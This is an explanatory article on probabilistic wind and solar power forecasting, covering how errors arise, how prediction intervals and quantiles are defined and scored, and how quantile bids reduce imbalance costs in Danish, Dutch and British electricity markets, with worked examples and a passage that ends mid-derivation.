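# Probabilistic forecasts of wind and solar power: why a single number falls short, and how prediction intervals are built and judged

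## From weather to power, and the forms a forecast can take

Wind and solar power forecasting estimates how much electricity a wind farm, a solar plant or a whole region will produce in a coming period, usually a half-hour or an hour long, from minutes to about a week ahead. Operators can reduce output but cannot raise it above what the weather allows, so the people who balance the electricity system and the producers who sell into it have to rely on forecasts. These forecasts serve different purposes depending on their lead time, which is the time between issuing a forecast and the period it covers. *Recent developments in multivariate wind and solar power forecasting*, by Sørensen, Nystrup and colleagues, describes the lead times used in Scandinavia: up to a few hours for managing reserves and trading during the day, 12 to 36 hours for selling on the main power exchange, and days for planning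 how to run large plants.

Forecast errors are expensive in Great Britain because producers settle every half-hour against the volume they sold in advance. *The Cost of Coverage* (Somers, 2026) describes how a shortfall in forecast wind helped push prices to £2,900 per MWh on 8 January 2025. Forecasts traditionally gave one number for each period. A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the whole range of possible outputs, and the reasons for wanting one come from how forecasters turn weather forecasts into power forecasts.

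### The forecasting chain

For the next hour or two, few forecasts are more accurate than one based on recent measurements of the farm's own output. Beyond a few hours, the forecast must start from numerical weather prediction, a computer simulation of the atmosphere. A weather service estimates the present state of the air from observations, then solves the equations of atmospheric physics forward in time on a grid of points. The grid can be coarse. In the American system that Somers used, the points are roughly 20 km apart. Since July 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has also run an AI model daily alongside its physics-based one. Kocsis and Baran (2026) report in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* that the AI model is ten times faster.

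A turbine's power curve converts wind speed into power output. Pinson (2013), in *Wind Energy*, uses the example of the Klim wind farm in western Denmark, which has 35 turbines of 600 kW each, for a total of 21 MW. One of these turbines produces nothing below 4 m/s. Its output then rises steeply to its maximum at 16 m/s and stays there until 25 m/s, when the turbine shuts down for safety. (Newer turbines reach full output at 12 to 15 m/s.) Between 4 and 16 m/s, an error of 1 m/s in the wind forecast changes the forecast output by 50 kW on average, or 8% of capacity. Between 16 and 25 m/s the same error makes almost no difference, but right at the cut-off it can change the forecast from full output to none.

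A whole farm is more complicated because its turbines shelter one another from the wind, hills and forest disturb the flow, and wind direction and air density also affect output. In hours when the measured wind at Klim was 10 m/s, the farm produced anything from 6 to 15 MW. Forecasters therefore tend to use data to learn how wind converts to power. *Evaluation of Wind Power Forecasts*, by Messner, Pinson and colleagues, describes a simple method and applies it to an Australian farm. The method pairs each past forecast of wind speed at 100 m with the power the farm then produced, and fits a separate straight line around each whole metre per second, giving the most weight to the forecasts nearest that speed. More elaborate methods do better. In *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (2026), models built from decision trees beat both a power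 curve and a physical model of turbine wakes at day-ahead forecasting, improving accuracy by up to 33% and 53% respectively.

Solar forecasting follows the same chain with different inputs. A panel's output is roughly proportional to the sunlight falling on it, minus some loss as the panel heats up. Forecasters can calculate the sun's position exactly, so most of the difficulty is in predicting cloud.

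The last step is correction with past measurements. Sørensen and colleagues describe a model that has served for wind farms in Denmark and Spain, with lead times k of up to 48 hours:

forecast for t + k = a₁ × (output now) + a₂ × (output one step ago) + b × (power-curve forecast for t + k) + daily cycle + constant

The forecast relies heavily on recent measurements at short lead times and mainly on the weather-based term further ahead. The forecaster re-estimates the coefficients as data arrive, multiplying the weight of each old observation by a factor λ, slightly below 1, at every step. With hourly data and λ = 0.999, an observation loses half its weight in about 29 days, so the model can adapt to turbine wear or changes in the surroundings. *A methodology for optimizing probabilistic wind power forecasting* (Stathopoulos, Galanis and colleagues, 2018) similarly uses a Kalman filter at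 four farms in Crete, which updates its estimate of the systematic error with every new observation and subtracts it from the forecast.

### Where the errors come from

Correction removes the part of the error that repeats. Much of what remains comes from the weather model. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small mistakes about its present state grow, and the model's grid is too coarse to resolve everything that happens at one site. Often the model predicts the right event at the wrong time. IEA Wind's *Variability and Predictability of Large-Scale Wind Power* (2025) gives the example of wind that was forecast to pick up at 10 am but picks up at noon, which makes the forecast badly wrong for two hours.

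Converting a wind forecast to power adds its own error, since the same wind can yield different amounts of power. Dantas and Browell (2025), in *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting*, separated this error from the weather forecast's error at 73 British wind farms. They took an ensemble, a set of weather forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions or models, and turned each of its fifty members into a range of possible power outputs. They measured weather uncertainty by the spread between members and conversion uncertainty by the average spread within a member. Conversion uncertainty was usually larger up to about 48 hours ahead. Weather uncertainty typically overtook it two to three days ahead, and sooner at sea than on land. The timing probably depends partly on their data, which included winds only at 10 m above the ground and only every six hours.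 Better inputs would shrink the conversion error, so weather uncertainty would overtake it sooner.

Some errors have nothing to do with weather. Turbines break down or stop for maintenance, and grid operators order farms to reduce output when the network cannot carry it, a practice called curtailment. Forecasters typically have no warning of these orders, according to *Model Selection, Adaptation, and Combination for Transfer Learning* (2022). A record of low output in a strong wind also misleads any model that learns from it. Möhrlen, Zack and colleagues (2019), in *Expert Group Report on Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions*, warn that undocumented outages and curtailments can spoil both the training of a forecast and its evaluation. Researchers mostly deal with this by cleaning the data. Dantas and Browell dropped the periods with curtailment and assumed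 that the forecaster knows how much of the farm is available. Somers also left out stopped and curtailed turbines. That is reasonable for studying methods, but a trader delivering metered energy will probably see somewhat larger errors than such studies report.

Error grows with lead time, at a rate that depends on the method. At Kelmarsh, a 12.3 MW English farm, Somers adjusted the ranges from several forecasting methods until they contained 90% of outcomes, then measured their width as a share of capacity. For persistence, which assumes that output will stay as it is, the width was 0.25 at 30 minutes, 0.56 at three hours and 1.11 at 24 hours. The last range is wider than the span from zero to full output, so it is useless as a forecast. For a tree-based model with weather forecasts among its inputs, the widths at the same lead times were 0.21, 0.36 and 0.41. Combining farms also reduces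 error, because their individual errors partly cancel. IEA Wind puts the reduction at about half for plants spread over a 500 km radius.

### One number, a distribution, or a set of paths

Before the hour arrives, its output is a random variable: a quantity with many possible values, each more or less likely. Write Y for it. The cumulative distribution function F gives, for every level y, the probability that output comes in at or below that level:

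F(y) = P(Y ≤ y)

A predictive distribution is a forecast of all of F. A point forecast reduces this distribution to one number for the output in the period, often the mean.

The quantile at level τ is found by inverting F. It is the value that output should stay below with probability τ, so the quantile at level 0.5 is the median. This definition has to be slightly more careful for wind power, because a farm can produce exactly nothing for hours on end. In general, the quantile is therefore the smallest value q for which F(q) is at least τ. If the chance of zero output is 20%, every quantile up to level 0.2 is zero. Forecasters can estimate a quantile directly by minimising an asymmetric error called the pinball loss.

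A hypothetical wind farm with a capacity of 100 MW illustrates these definitions. Its point forecast is 40 MW for both hour A and hour B. In hour A the wind is steady, and output is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 50 MW. In hour B a weather front is due at an uncertain time, and output is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 80 MW.

| | Hour A | Hour B |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast (mean and median) | 40 MW | 40 MW |
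| F(y) within the range | (y − 30) / 20 | y / 80 |
| Quantile at level τ | 30 + 20τ | 80τ |
| Quantile at level 0.05 | 31 MW | 4 MW |
| Quantile at level 0.95 | 49 MW | 76 MW |
| Probability of less than 20 MW | 0 | 25% |

A forecaster can turn an ensemble into a predictive distribution by converting every member to power and counting how many fall below each level. But Dantas and Browell point out that raw ensembles are usually biased at any particular site, and that their members differ too little to reflect the range of outcomes there. Counting members also leaves out the uncertainty in the conversion to power unless the forecaster adds it.

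Separate distributions for each hour don't show how output in different hours is related. If the front in hour B comes late, output in the next hour will probably be low too, which matters a great deal to someone running a battery. A scenario, or trajectory, is one complete path of output through all the hours, and often across several sites. Pinson builds scenarios by drawing correlated random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each hour, and taking the quantile of that hour's distribution at the level drawn. A draw of 0.75 in both of the imaginary hours would give 45 MW in hour A and 60 MW in hour B.

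### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual output with a stated probability, written 1 − α, so α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. The stated probability is the interval's nominal coverage. Empirical coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside their intervals over a series of forecasts.

Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, distinguishes a prediction interval from a confidence interval, which is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity such as a long-run average. Usage is loose in practice, and Stathopoulos and colleagues call their prediction intervals confidence intervals, but the two can differ greatly in width. Suppose a forecaster has records of 400 independent hours like hour B, with an average output of 40 MW. A 90% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 38 to 42 MW, and four times as many records would halve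 its width. The 90% prediction interval for the next such hour runs from 4 to 76 MW, and more records would not narrow it, because output varies that much from one such hour to the next.

Many different ranges contain 90% of the probability, so a forecaster also needs a rule for choosing one. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, define the central interval as the range between the quantiles at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2, which leaves equal probability on either side. The shortest interval is the narrowest range with the required coverage. The central 90% intervals for hours A and B are 31 to 49 MW and 4 to 76 MW. These are also shortest intervals, because both distributions are flat and any range of the same length within them has the same coverage, so 30 to 48 MW would serve equally well for hour A. The two rules give different intervals on a calm night when the probability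 density falls in a straight line from its peak at zero output to nothing at 40 MW. The central interval is then about 1 to 31 MW, and the shortest is 0 to 27 MW. The central interval leaves out the outputs closest to zero, which are the most likely. Forecasters still mostly use it because its ends are ordinary quantiles.

Each interval covers a single hour. If two consecutive hours each have a correct 90% interval, the chance that both outcomes fall inside is between 80% and 90%. For 24 independent hours, the chance that all the outcomes fall inside would be only 8%. Real hours are not independent, and Chatfield points out that the chance for a whole day cannot be calculated from the separate intervals.

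### Coverage over all hours and coverage in windy hours

A forecasting situation is everything the forecaster knows when issuing the forecast, such as the predicted wind speed. An interval has marginal coverage of 90% if it contains the outcome 90% of the time on average over all situations. It has conditional coverage of 90% if it does so in each situation separately. This is a much stricter requirement, and according to *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022), no method can guarantee it without assumptions about the distribution.

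A forecast can easily have the weak property without the strong one. Suppose hours like A and hours like B are equally common, and a forecaster issues the same interval, 8 to 72 MW, for all of them. It contains every outcome in the A hours and 80% of those in the B hours. Its marginal coverage is exactly 90%, but it is far too wide for every A hour and too narrow for every B hour. Poor coverage in rare conditions is even harder to detect from an average. If one hour in ten is windy, 63% coverage in the windy hours and 93% in the rest still average 90%.

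Somers found this pattern at two British wind farms. The adjusted day-ahead intervals came close to 90% coverage overall, but several methods covered too much in low wind and too little in high wind. Windy periods were rare but accounted for over a third of the energy that fell outside the intervals, nearly all of it above the upper end. Adjusting the intervals separately for low, medium and high forecast wind brought coverage in the high group to between 87% and 92%.

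In the same study, the weather model had forecast average wind in 16% of the periods that turned out to be very windy. Coverage in those periods fell to about 55%, even with the separate adjustment, which meant real losses for whoever sold the power. But Somers selected the periods by their outcomes, and even a perfect forecast looks bad when judged that way. For example, among A hours in which output came in above 45 MW, the exactly correct interval of 31 to 49 MW contains only 80% of outcomes. It is fair to expect 90% coverage in hours when strong wind was forecast, but some shortfall is unavoidable in hours chosen because the forecast missed the wind. We can't tell from the 55% alone how much of that shortfall a better forecast would have prevented.

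## What a single number reports and what it leaves out

Yang and Kleissl (2023) point out in *Summarizing ensemble NWP forecasts for grid operators* that grid operators often require only one number per period from each wind or solar plant. A forecaster with a predictive distribution must then pick one number to represent it. On the calm night described earlier, for example, the mean is 13.3 MW, the median is 11.7 MW and the most likely output is zero. Any of these could serve as the point forecast, and the best choice depends on how the recipient measures errors.

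### The best number under each error measure

Write x for the point forecast. If the recipient squares each error and averages the squares, the expected result splits into two parts:

E[(Y − x)²] = variance of Y + (mean of Y − x)²

The forecaster has no control over the variance, so the best x is the mean.

The forecast that minimizes expected absolute error is the median of the output distribution. Raising a forecast x slightly increases the error by that amount when output is below x and reduces it by the same amount when output is above x. Raising x therefore lowers the expected error as long as output is more likely to be above x than below it, which stops being true at the median.

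The pinball loss at level τ puts different weights on the two sides:

loss = τ × (y − x) if output y is at or above the forecast x

loss = (1 − τ) × (x − y) if output y is below the forecast x

At level 0.9, a forecast of 30 MW has a loss of 9 if output is 40 MW but only 1 if output is 20 MW, so it is better to forecast too high than too low. At level 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error. As in the argument for the median, raising the forecast x slightly increases the loss by 1 − τ per unit with probability F(x) and reduces it by τ per unit with probability 1 − F(x). The expected increase and decrease balance when F(x) = τ, so the best forecast is the quantile at level τ.

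The table gives the expected errors on the calm night for three possible forecasts. RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error, so it is in MW.

| Forecast | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Pinball loss at level 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3 MW (mean) | **9.43** | 7.90 | 3.95 |
| 11.7 MW (median) | 9.57 | **7.81** | 3.58 |
| 6.5 MW (quantile at level 0.3) | 11.62 | 8.82 | **3.05** |

Each forecast scores best on its own measure. The mean and the median nearly tie on the first two measures because their values are close, but the low quantile's RMSE is 23% higher than the best one.

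Messner and colleagues found much the same with real data from GEFCom2014, an energy forecasting competition. They fitted the local regression described earlier to data from one Australian wind farm three times, changing only the loss it minimised. They trained each version on the first 10,000 hours and used it to forecast the remaining 6,789, with weather forecasts 25 to 48 hours ahead as input. The scores below are percentages, with output measured as a share of capacity.

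| Loss minimised in fitting | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Pinball loss at level 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | **3.46** | 14.27 | 7.27 |
| Absolute error | **3.46** | **13.54** | 6.61 |
| Pinball loss at level 0.3 | 4.63 | 15.29 | **5.67** |

The first two models are equal on squared error, and the third is worse. But if each unit of shortfall costs 0.7 and each unit of surplus 0.3, the third model is the cheapest, by 14% over the next cheapest. All three models had the same data and the same form, so this difference doesn't show which method is more skilful. The result is also for only one farm, and the ranking was different over the first 200 test hours alone.

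Messner and colleagues argue that hardly any costs in wind power grow with the square of the error, although squared error is a very popular loss function. The cost of reserve energy comes closest, since reserve energy tends to get more expensive as the operator needs more of it. Costs more often grow in proportion to the error, sometimes at different rates for surplus and shortfall. The pinball loss describes these unequal rates, which is why the best market bid is a quantile, as Pinson explains.

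Some uses don't fit any of these measures. A maintenance crew, for example, wants an hour in which the farm produces nothing. There were 594 such hours among the 6,789 in the test. The model fitted to absolute error forecast zero only four times and was right once. A crude rule, which forecast zero whenever the predicted wind was below 3 m/s, found 206 of the 594 hours but also gave 305 false alarms. Overall, the rule was right about whether output would be zero in 6,096 hours, fewer than the model's 6,193. The model forecasts the median, which is zero only when the chance of zero output is at least 50%, and that is rare a day ahead. A crew might well act on a 30% chance, but a forecast of the median doesn't show it.

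### Gneiting's argument about point forecasts

Gneiting (2009) generalizes these observations in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, arguing that it is not meaningful to ask for "some" point forecast and then score it by "some" error measure. He illustrates this with a simulated asset price that is usually low and occasionally very high. One forecaster, the statistician, knows exactly how the simulation works and always forecasts the true mean. Another, the pessimist, forecasts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist has the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97.

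The statistician lost because she forecast the mean and Gneiting scored her on absolute error, for which the best forecast is the median. In this simulation the median is less than half the mean. Had she forecast the median, her error would have been 0.86. On squared error, for which the best forecast is the mean, she beats the pessimist, with an error of 5.07 against 7.61.

Gneiting calls a score S consistent for a summary T of the distribution if reporting that summary always gives the best expected score. Formally, for every distribution F in the class considered and every alternative forecast x:

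E[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)], where Y has distribution F

A score is strictly consistent for a summary of the forecast distribution if reporting that summary gives the best expected score and no other number does equally well. A summary is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent score exists for it. The mean and the quantiles are elicitable. Some useful summaries are not, including the average over the worst few percent of outcomes, which financial firms use to measure risk. A producer who asked a forecaster for that average alone would have no score that always made honest reporting the forecaster's best choice.

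Gneiting recommends that whoever requests the forecast either announce the error measure in advance or name the summary they want and use a score that is consistent for it. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) extends the theory to a loss that grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. The best forecast under this loss is a compromise between the mean and the median. Percentage errors, popular in business, are a poor choice for wind because they involve dividing by the actual output, which is often zero. Gneiting also shows that they favour forecasts that are much too low.

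Researchers still mix squared-error and absolute-error measures. *ECTO* (2026), which presents a model for wind power, uses mean squared error to choose between models and also reports mean absolute error. The toolbox of *SolarBench* (2026), a benchmark for very short-term solar forecasts, computes both. *Supporting renewable energy planning and operation with data-driven high-resolution ensemble weather forecast* (2025) scores the mean of an ensemble on both measures, although the median is the right forecast to use for absolute error. *Improving probabilistic wind speed forecasting using M-Rice distribution and spatial data integration* (2023) recommends using the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. Using the same number for both probably does little harm when the forecast distribution is roughly symmetric, but it matters more near zero or full output, where the distribution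 is lopsided.

Yang and Kleissl tested the theory on ECMWF ensemble forecasts of sunlight. Whichever score they used, numbers chosen to suit it were consistently more accurate than the weather service's single best-guess forecast. Yet in many scenarios the more accurate numbers would have earned less money under the penalties that grid operators impose. This fits Gneiting's argument quite well, because the loss that matters to the producer is the operator's fee schedule. If an operator charges nothing for small errors and a fee above some threshold, a number chosen to minimise squared error need not minimise the fees.

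### What the power curve does to an average

Forecasters can also go wrong by averaging at the wrong stage. Suppose a farm's output is proportional to the cube of wind speed and reaches its maximum of 100 MW at 12 m/s:

output = 100 × (wind speed / 12)³ MW

If the wind is equally likely to be 6 or 10 m/s, its average speed is 8 m/s, which the formula converts to 29.6 MW. But the farm will produce either 12.5 or 57.9 MW, which average 35.2 MW. Converting the average wind speed to power therefore gives a forecast 16% below the average output. This method underestimates average output wherever the power curve bends upwards, because a rise in wind speed adds more power than an equal fall removes.

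Near full output, the curve flattens and the bias reverses. If the wind will be either 10 or 14 m/s, the average speed of 12 m/s converts to 100 MW, but the mean output is 78.9 MW. *Uncertainty of Short-term Wind Power Forecasts*, written in 2004 (Kariniotakis and Pinson, 2023), describes both effects in practice. Forecasts tend to be too low when they predict very little power and too high when they predict nearly full output.

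Below the shutdown speed, more wind never means less power, so converting the median wind speed gives the median output. In the example with winds of 6 or 10 m/s, any number between 12.5 and 57.9 MW is a median, so 29.6 MW is a perfectly good forecast when judged by absolute error, though it is wrong as a mean. To get every summary right, the forecaster has to convert the whole distribution of wind speed, as *Integrative Density Forecast and Uncertainty Quantification of Wind Power Generation* (2018) does, and then summarise the result.

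The mean can be correct and still be an unlikely outcome. Suppose a storm is likely to bring the wind close to the speed at which turbines shut down. Output will be 100 MW if the wind stays just below that speed and 0 MW if it goes above, with equal chance. The mean is 50 MW, which almost never occurs. (Turbines in a real farm are exposed to slightly different winds and may not all stop together, so some output in between is possible.) A forecast of 50 MW still minimizes the expected squared error. Absolute error can't be used to choose a forecast here, because every forecast from 0 to 100 MW has an expected absolute error of 50 MW. A grid operator who reads "50 MW" might prepare for 40 or 60 MW, but needs to know whether there is enough backup to replace the whole farm.

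### Why one average error does not fit every forecast

A simple way to show the uncertainty in a point forecast is to attach the forecaster's usual error, for example 40 MW plus or minus 10. This can mislead because the size and shape of the errors change from one forecast to the next.

Part of this comes from the slope of the power curve. In the cubic example, a 1 m/s difference in wind speed changes output by about 6 MW at around 6 m/s and by about 17 MW at around 10 m/s. On the flat part of the curve, as at Klim, the same difference hardly changes output. *Weather-Driven Flexibility Reserve Procurement* (2022), a study of offshore wind in New York, therefore divides the curve into four regions. It first models the chance that the wind ends up in a different region from the forecast, and then the distribution of wind-speed errors for each region.

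Forecast errors are also limited because output can't fall below zero or rise above capacity. For a 100 MW farm, "5 plus or minus 10" includes negative output, and "98 plus or minus 10" includes output above capacity. If the distribution of output has a mean of m MW, its standard deviation can be at most √(m × (100 − m)) MW. That limit is 22 MW for a mean of 5 MW and 50 MW for a mean of 50 MW, and the storm example reaches the latter. When the forecast is 5 MW, output can fall short by at most 5 MW but can exceed the forecast by far more, so the errors are skewed. Near full output, they are skewed the other way.

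Large regions show the same pattern. In *An effective method for modeling wind power forecast uncertainty*, Mauch, Apt and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts with output for the whole Texas grid in 2009 and 2010. The forecasts were too high by only 0.7% of capacity on average, but they tended to be too low when they predicted little wind power and too high when they predicted a lot. The errors were also skewed in opposite directions for low and high forecasts. Texas had curtailed an estimated 17% of its wind generation in 2009, so the comparison relied on estimates of what the farms would otherwise have produced. This is unlikely to explain the result, because the bias was similar in the Midwest, where curtailment was only 2 to 6% a month.

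The bias could arise without any mistake if the Texas forecasts were medians, because the skew would put them below the mean at low output and above it at high output. Whatever the cause, a user could remove the bias by adjusting the forecast at each level, but the remaining errors would still be lopsided and their size would still depend on the level, so no single "plus or minus" could describe them.

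### The same forecaster in settled and unsettled weather

Two forecasts of 40 MW can also carry quite different risks because some weather is harder to predict. Kariniotakis and Pinson looked for a warning sign that a forecaster could calculate in advance. They compared the latest power forecast for a Danish wind farm with forecasts for the same hours based on weather predictions issued 6, 12 and 18 hours earlier. If the older and newer forecasts agreed, the weather was probably easy to predict. The researchers summarised the disagreement over the next 24 hours in one index, as a percentage of capacity, and over three years compared it with the errors that followed.

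The model's average error was 9.23% of capacity. In one settled period the average error over 24 hours was 5.83%, and in one unsettled period it was 15.42%. The index separated such periods fairly well:

| Disagreement between forecasts (% of capacity) | Chance that the 24-hour error exceeds the model's average | Chance that it exceeds twice the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | 1% | 0% |
| 2.5 to 5 | 13% | 1% |
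| 5 to 10 | 42% | 4% |
| 10 to 15 | 65% | 8% |
| 15 to 20 | 78% | 18% |

A user who knew only the 9.23% would have prepared equally for all these periods, too much for those in the top row and too little for those in the bottom row. The index gives only odds: even with the greatest disagreement, about one period in five had a below-average error. Kariniotakis and Pinson also calculated these chances from the same three years that the chances describe, so the rule might do somewhat worse in a new year. But the gap between 1% and 78% is too large for that alone to explain.

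The next step is to estimate the error separately for each kind of situation. *Efficient Scenario Generation for Chance-constrained Economic Dispatch Considering Ambient Wind Conditions* (2023) points out that this is difficult in practice because wind, temperature and output vary continuously, so no past hour matches the coming one exactly. The forecaster has to decide which past hours are similar enough to learn from.

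### Whether a better point forecast would be enough

What a point forecast leaves out would matter less if the forecast were much more accurate, and point forecasts are improving. A 2026 presentation from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) cites a comparison in which GraphCast, an AI weather model, beat ECMWF's leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 test targets.

Better accuracy reduces the risk in every hour, but it doesn't show where the remaining risk is. In the earlier example, output could be anywhere from 30 to 50 MW in hour A and anywhere from 0 to 80 MW in hour B. If a better model halves both ranges around the same forecast of 40 MW, the mean absolute error over the two hours falls from 12.5 to 6.25 MW. An operator who gets into trouble below 30 MW still faces no risk in hour A and a 25% risk in hour B, but the point forecast is 40 MW for both.

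A lower average error can hide a greater risk. If one forecast is always wrong by 6 MW, and another is wrong by 2 MW in 95% of hours and by 60 MW in the rest, the second has the lower mean absolute error, 4.9 MW. Its RMSE of 13.6 MW shows that large errors occur, but not when to expect them.

A single number would be enough if errors were so small that knowing the range would not change anyone's decisions. Day-ahead wind forecasts are far less accurate than that, as the wide ranges at Kelmarsh showed. Weather services still estimate uncertainty as well as pursuing accuracy. In December 2025, for example, the American weather agency NOAA put an ensemble version of GraphCast into operation.

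Better scores for point forecasts also don't show whether a stated range is reliable. Two forecasts with the same mean have the same RMSE, even if one gives a range of 10 MW and the other 80 MW. Gensler, Sick and Vogt (2018), in *A review of uncertainty representations and metaverification of uncertainty assessment techniques*, conclude that other measures are needed to judge a predictive distribution, even though these are harder to understand than the distance between a forecast and the outcome.

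## When a distribution leads to better decisions

A producer who sells wind power a day ahead has to commit to a quantity before knowing the output. The producer then settles any difference at imbalance prices, and a missing MWh rarely costs the same as a surplus one. If shortages cost more, it makes sense to sell less than the expected output. How much less depends on how far output could fall, which can differ greatly between two hours with the same expected output.

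This argument also depends on two conditions. The uncertainty has to change from hour to hour, because otherwise the producer could work out one safety margin from experience and subtract it from every point forecast. The producer also needs a reasonable idea of what surplus and shortage will cost. Wind power clearly meets the first condition, as the Danish forecasts in settled and unsettled weather showed. The second is harder to meet, because imbalance prices depend on what happens to the whole system on the day.

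### The best bid when surplus and shortage cost different amounts

Suppose each MWh of surplus costs the producer c₁ and each MWh of shortage costs c₂, compared with having sold exactly what the farm produced. If the advance price is €60 per MWh, surplus power sells for €50 per MWh, and replacing missing power costs €90 per MWh, then c₁ is €10 and c₂ is €30.

The producer pays c₁ per MWh when output is above the bid and c₂ per MWh when it is below. This cost is the pinball loss at level c₁ / (c₁ + c₂), multiplied by c₁ + c₂. The quantile at that level minimises the pinball loss, so it is also the best bid:

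F(bid) = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

Above this level, raising the bid increases the expected cost of shortage by more than it reduces the expected cost of surplus. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many will sell.

If each MWh of surplus costs €10 and each MWh of shortage costs €30, the quantile level is 0.25. In hour A, output is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 50 MW, so the 25% quantile is 35 MW. In hour B, output is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 80 MW, so the 25% quantile is 20 MW. A bid of 40 MW in hour B has an expected surplus of 10 MWh, which costs €100, and an expected shortage of 10 MWh, which costs €300, for a total of €400. A bid of 20 MW has an expected surplus of 22.5 MWh, which costs €225, and an expected shortage of 2.5 MWh, which costs €75, for a total of €300.

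The table compares the two bids with a simpler rule of always selling 8 MW less than the point forecast. A margin of 8 MW is the best fixed margin for these two hours.

| Bidding rule | Bids in hours A and B | Expected cost, hour A | Expected cost, hour B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 40 and 40 MW | €100 | €400 | €500 |
| Point forecast minus 8 MW | 32 and 32 MW | €84 | €336 | €420 |
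| 25% quantile | 35 and 20 MW | €75 | €300 | €375 |

The quantile bids save €125 in total. The fixed margin saves €80 without any hourly distribution, because the producer only needs to know that shortages are expensive. The other €45 comes from knowing that hour B is riskier than hour A. Comparing quantile bids only with point forecasts therefore attributes the full €125 to the distribution.

Sometimes the distribution adds nothing. If surplus and shortage cost the same, the best bid is the median, which is 40 MW in both hours. If the costs were unequal but never changed, the producer could ask the forecaster for just the 25% quantile and use it as a point forecast. In practice, the costs vary from hour to hour and between users of the same forecast, so the best quantile also varies. With the whole distribution, each user can pick the quantile they need.

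### Quantile bids in the Dutch and Danish markets

Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis (2007), in *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power*, tested bids based on predictive distributions for a wind farm in the Dutch market over a year. They found that using the forecast's uncertainty increased the farm's revenue.

Quantile bids can reduce the producer's imbalance costs while increasing the volume of imbalance the grid operator has to deal with. In hour B, lowering the bid from 40 to 20 MW raises the expected imbalance from 20 to 25 MWh, because the producer accepts a lot of cheap surplus to avoid a little expensive shortage.

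Zugno, Jónsson and Pinson (2013), in *Trading wind energy on the basis of probabilistic forecasts*, note that the Dutch study used yearly or quarterly averages of imbalance prices to choose its bids. They instead forecast the penalties for each hour in the Nordic market of 2008. A producer there paid a penalty only if its imbalance was in the same direction as the whole system's, so a farm with a surplus lost nothing if the system was short of power. Zugno and colleagues proved that a small producer can put the expected penalties into the same formula. For example, if there is a 40% chance that surplus will cost €25 per MWh and a 30% chance that shortage will cost €100, the expected penalties are €10 and €30, and the best bid is again the 25% quantile.

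The proof assumes that the penalties are independent of the farm's output, and Zugno and colleagues acknowledge that weather can affect both. If the wind at one farm is stronger than forecast, it is probably stronger than forecast at neighbouring farms too, so the system is more likely to have a surplus when the farm has one.

They simulated ten months of trading in eastern Denmark using forecasts of output, penalties and the direction of the system's imbalance. They also tested cautious versions of the strategy, which kept the bid no more than 10% or 20% away from the point forecast. Imbalance is measured in hours of production at full capacity.

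| Bid | Imbalance cost per MW of capacity | Total imbalance (hours) | Imbalance with a penalty (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | €4,077 | 485 | 207 |
| Best quantile | €3,623 | 1,272 | 269 |
| Best quantile, within 10% of point forecast | €3,460 | 491 | 183 |
| Best quantile, within 20% of point forecast | €3,108 | 526 | 173 |

Without a limit, the quantile strategy cut the imbalance cost by 11% but made the total imbalance 2.6 times as large. The formula gives extreme bids when one kind of imbalance seems very unlikely to incur a penalty. If that kind is surplus, c₁ is close to zero and so is the best bid. If the direction forecast is wrong, the producer pays a penalty on almost the entire output.

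The version with a 20% limit did better, cutting the cost by 24%. If all the forecasts had been correct, a limit could not have raised expected revenue, so its success suggests that the market forecasts were not good enough to justify extreme bids. Part of the improvement may also have been luck, since a few very bad hours accounted for much of the cost.

The size of these gains is also doubtful because producers had to bid by noon the day before, but the simulation used forecasts of the direction of the system's imbalance from only one hour ahead. Zugno and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the results. It matters a lot because the direction forecast largely determines how high or low to bid. Even with this advantage, the best strategy in the table raised total revenue by only 1%, because imbalance costs were a small part of revenue.

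In hour B, a wrong guess about penalties can outweigh the benefit of a good output forecast. A bid of 20 MW costs €300 on average if surplus costs €10 and shortage €30. If the penalties are reversed, the same bid costs €700 on average, whereas bidding the point forecast would still cost €400. To limit this risk, *Distributionally robust trading strategies for renewable energy producers* (Pinson, 2023) develops bids that allow for errors in both the output distribution and the estimated chance of each penalty.

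### A market in which the mean is enough

The newsvendor argument depends on how the market charges for imbalance, and the British market does this differently from the Nordic market of 2008. In Britain, surplus and shortage settle at the same price, which can be above or below the day-ahead price, so a producer can gain or lose from an imbalance.

*The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that used this market. From February to May 2024, teams sold the output of the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm and all the solar power in the east of England, about 3.6 GW in total. They submitted real bids every day for the next day, so nobody could tune a method to known outcomes. Sixty-six teams took part and 24 finished.

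For each half-hour, write x for the energy sold in advance, y for the energy produced, D for the day-ahead price and S for the imbalance price. The organisers calculated revenue as

R = x × D + (y − x) × (S − 0.07 × (y − x))

The 0.07 is the producer's own effect on the price. Each MWh of surplus lowers the imbalance price by £0.07, and each MWh of shortage raises it by the same amount.

To find the best bid before y, D and S are known, take the expected value of R and see how it changes as x rises. Each extra MWh sold in advance earns D but gives up S, and it also changes the price effect. The expected gain per extra MWh is

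E[D] − E[S] + 0.14 × (E[Y] − x)

This reaches zero at

best bid = E[Y] − E[S − D] / 0.14

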